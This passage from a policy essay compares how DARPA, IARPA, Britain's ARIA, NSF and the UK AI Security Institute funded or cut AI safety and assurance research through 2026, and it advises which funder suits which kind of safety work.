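DARPA looks fairly secure in late 2026. The president's request for fiscal 2027 is about 17 percent above the agency's 2026 budget, although Congress has the final say. Funding for DARPA's AI research is less certain, since the administration had proposed cutting it by about a quarter in 2026. Winchell, the director since May 2025, previously ran a Pentagon portfolio on AI and autonomy and has also worked with an AI security start-up. He therefore knows the field well, mostly from the perspective of people who want to use AI in the military.

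IARPA's position is much weaker. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0, which AP's *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office* (2025) reported would cut staff by 40 percent and save more than $700 million a year. Gabbard resigned in 2026, and her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte, cut the staff by roughly another 30 percent in five rounds of layoffs. If both figures are right and the second cut applied to the staff who remained, ODNI has about 42 percent of its original workforce (0.6 × 0.7). The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026) estimated that fewer than 1,000 people were left.

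The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Director of National Intelligence in July. He thinks ODNI should oversee other agencies as a board of directors would and withdraw from operational work, according to GovConWire's *Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how this would affect IARPA, which funds research but doesn't run intelligence operations.

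IARPA also has new leaders. Its *Leadership* page shows that Russell Miller became director in December 2025 and Jack Cooper became deputy in August 2026, and that both research offices have acting heads. Miller's named priorities include sensors, microelectronics, commercial space and "applied SI" ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI). They don't include AI assurance, though the list ends with "other priorities".

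IARPA's recent announcements follow the same pattern. None of the five AI programs it announced in April 2026 is about making AI safer. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes one that uses a video's sounds to find where it was filmed and another that helps engineers choose parts for electrical circuits. In July, IARPA (2026) opened an online marketplace where intelligence agencies can find products that companies have already developed. That could be useful to analysts, but it isn't a way to fund five years of uncertain research. The main exception now is BENGAL, which is still running.

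Congress might push IARPA back toward safety. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require the agency to study how intelligence agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, and what happens when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones. Few private funders could study these safety questions with classified information. The bill has not become law, and the public report doesn't give a funding amount for either study.

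### Britain tries the same model with a safety aim

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its program directors much the same freedom as DARPA's managers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began with the explicit aim of reducing risks from advanced AI. In the original plan, an AI system might design controls for a power grid and prove that they met a safety requirement in a mathematical model of the grid. Separate software would check the proof before anyone used the controls.

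The plan had three parts: build the mathematical tools, train AI to use them, and try the results in real industries. For the second part, ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant, with applications due on October 1. It had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple thought he would probably have picked no winner, because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary skills to appear without ARIA's help. A colleague suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

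The third part also changed. One aim of the program had been to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive.

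Under the new plan, published in May 2026, teams of AI agents would write software along with proofs that it is correct. Dalrymple's favorite early test was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also expected frontier companies to train their models on the program's proof problems, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. This training would be another way the program advances AI capabilities, though a model that is better at proving software correct could help defenders a great deal.

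So far the program has produced more tools and theory than deployed systems. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and is now testing tools with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many of the theory projects as active and others as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on the theory of AI safety. The "closed" label may only mean that the contract ended.

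ARIA's experience partly supports the case for strong program managers. Dalrymple avoided spending £18 million on something companies would probably do anyway, while a committee might have gone ahead because applicants had already done the work. But despite its explicit safety aim, the program moved from its first problem to secure software, which DARPA has funded for years. ARIA is better protected from politics than IARPA because the law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it before 2032.

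### Grants without a program manager in charge

NSF used a more traditional approach for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it funded jointly with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the program. NSF called for proposals in February 2023 and announced $10.9 million in awards, less than half the lowest funding estimate for Explainable AI's main teams.

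NSF wanted researchers to establish safety "with high levels of confidence" and to watch for unsafe behavior in use. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon 2023) describes a University of Pennsylvania project to combine design-time guarantees with systems that adapt later. Penn had been one of the teams working on the same problem in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, so the philanthropists' money sometimes funded work close to DARPA's interests.

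NSF grants come with fewer conditions. Outside experts review the proposals, researchers can normally publish freely, and nobody stops a project after nine months because it missed a target. But no manager makes the teams compare their methods on a common test. The NSF program also ended quickly. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. NSF's funding is also subject to politics. The president proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for 2026, though Congress refused.

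The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, funds alignment research more directly. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic. Researchers in other countries could apply for up to £1 million each, plus computing resources. By February 2026, new contributors including OpenAI had helped raise the total to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

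The institute can fund research that would be hard to justify to military leaders, such as how to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors. Some of the grant money comes from companies whose models the research may criticize, which creates a conflict of interest. The institute also changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025, so the security framing is present in Britain too.

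### Matching the work to the funder

DARPA is a sensible first choice for work on containing a model, attacking its monitors or securing the software around it, if the contract counts as fundamental research. Independent testers should hold back some attacks, as TrojAI's testers held back models, and the team should know who will maintain its software after the program ends. AI Forge could meet these conditions, but a one-year project needs models and computing power from its first month.

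IARPA makes sense as a partner when the research depends on problems particular to intelligence agencies, such as whether a model reveals secrets over a long series of questions. Until IARPA's leadership and priorities settle, planning several years of work around a program it hasn't yet funded is risky.

Research on how goals form, or how to recognize a deceptive model, needs a funder that can wait while researchers work out what to measure. NSF, philanthropists and the UK institute are better suited to it, particularly if the team is international or wants to share its results with developers everywhere. If the work requires access to the internals of a frontier model, the researchers should first get the company's written promise to provide it, whoever funds the work.

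Becoming a program manager is worth considering for a US citizen who has a testable idea and can name an office that would use the result. Someone whose main aim is to slow military adoption of AI would spend several years working against the agency's purpose.
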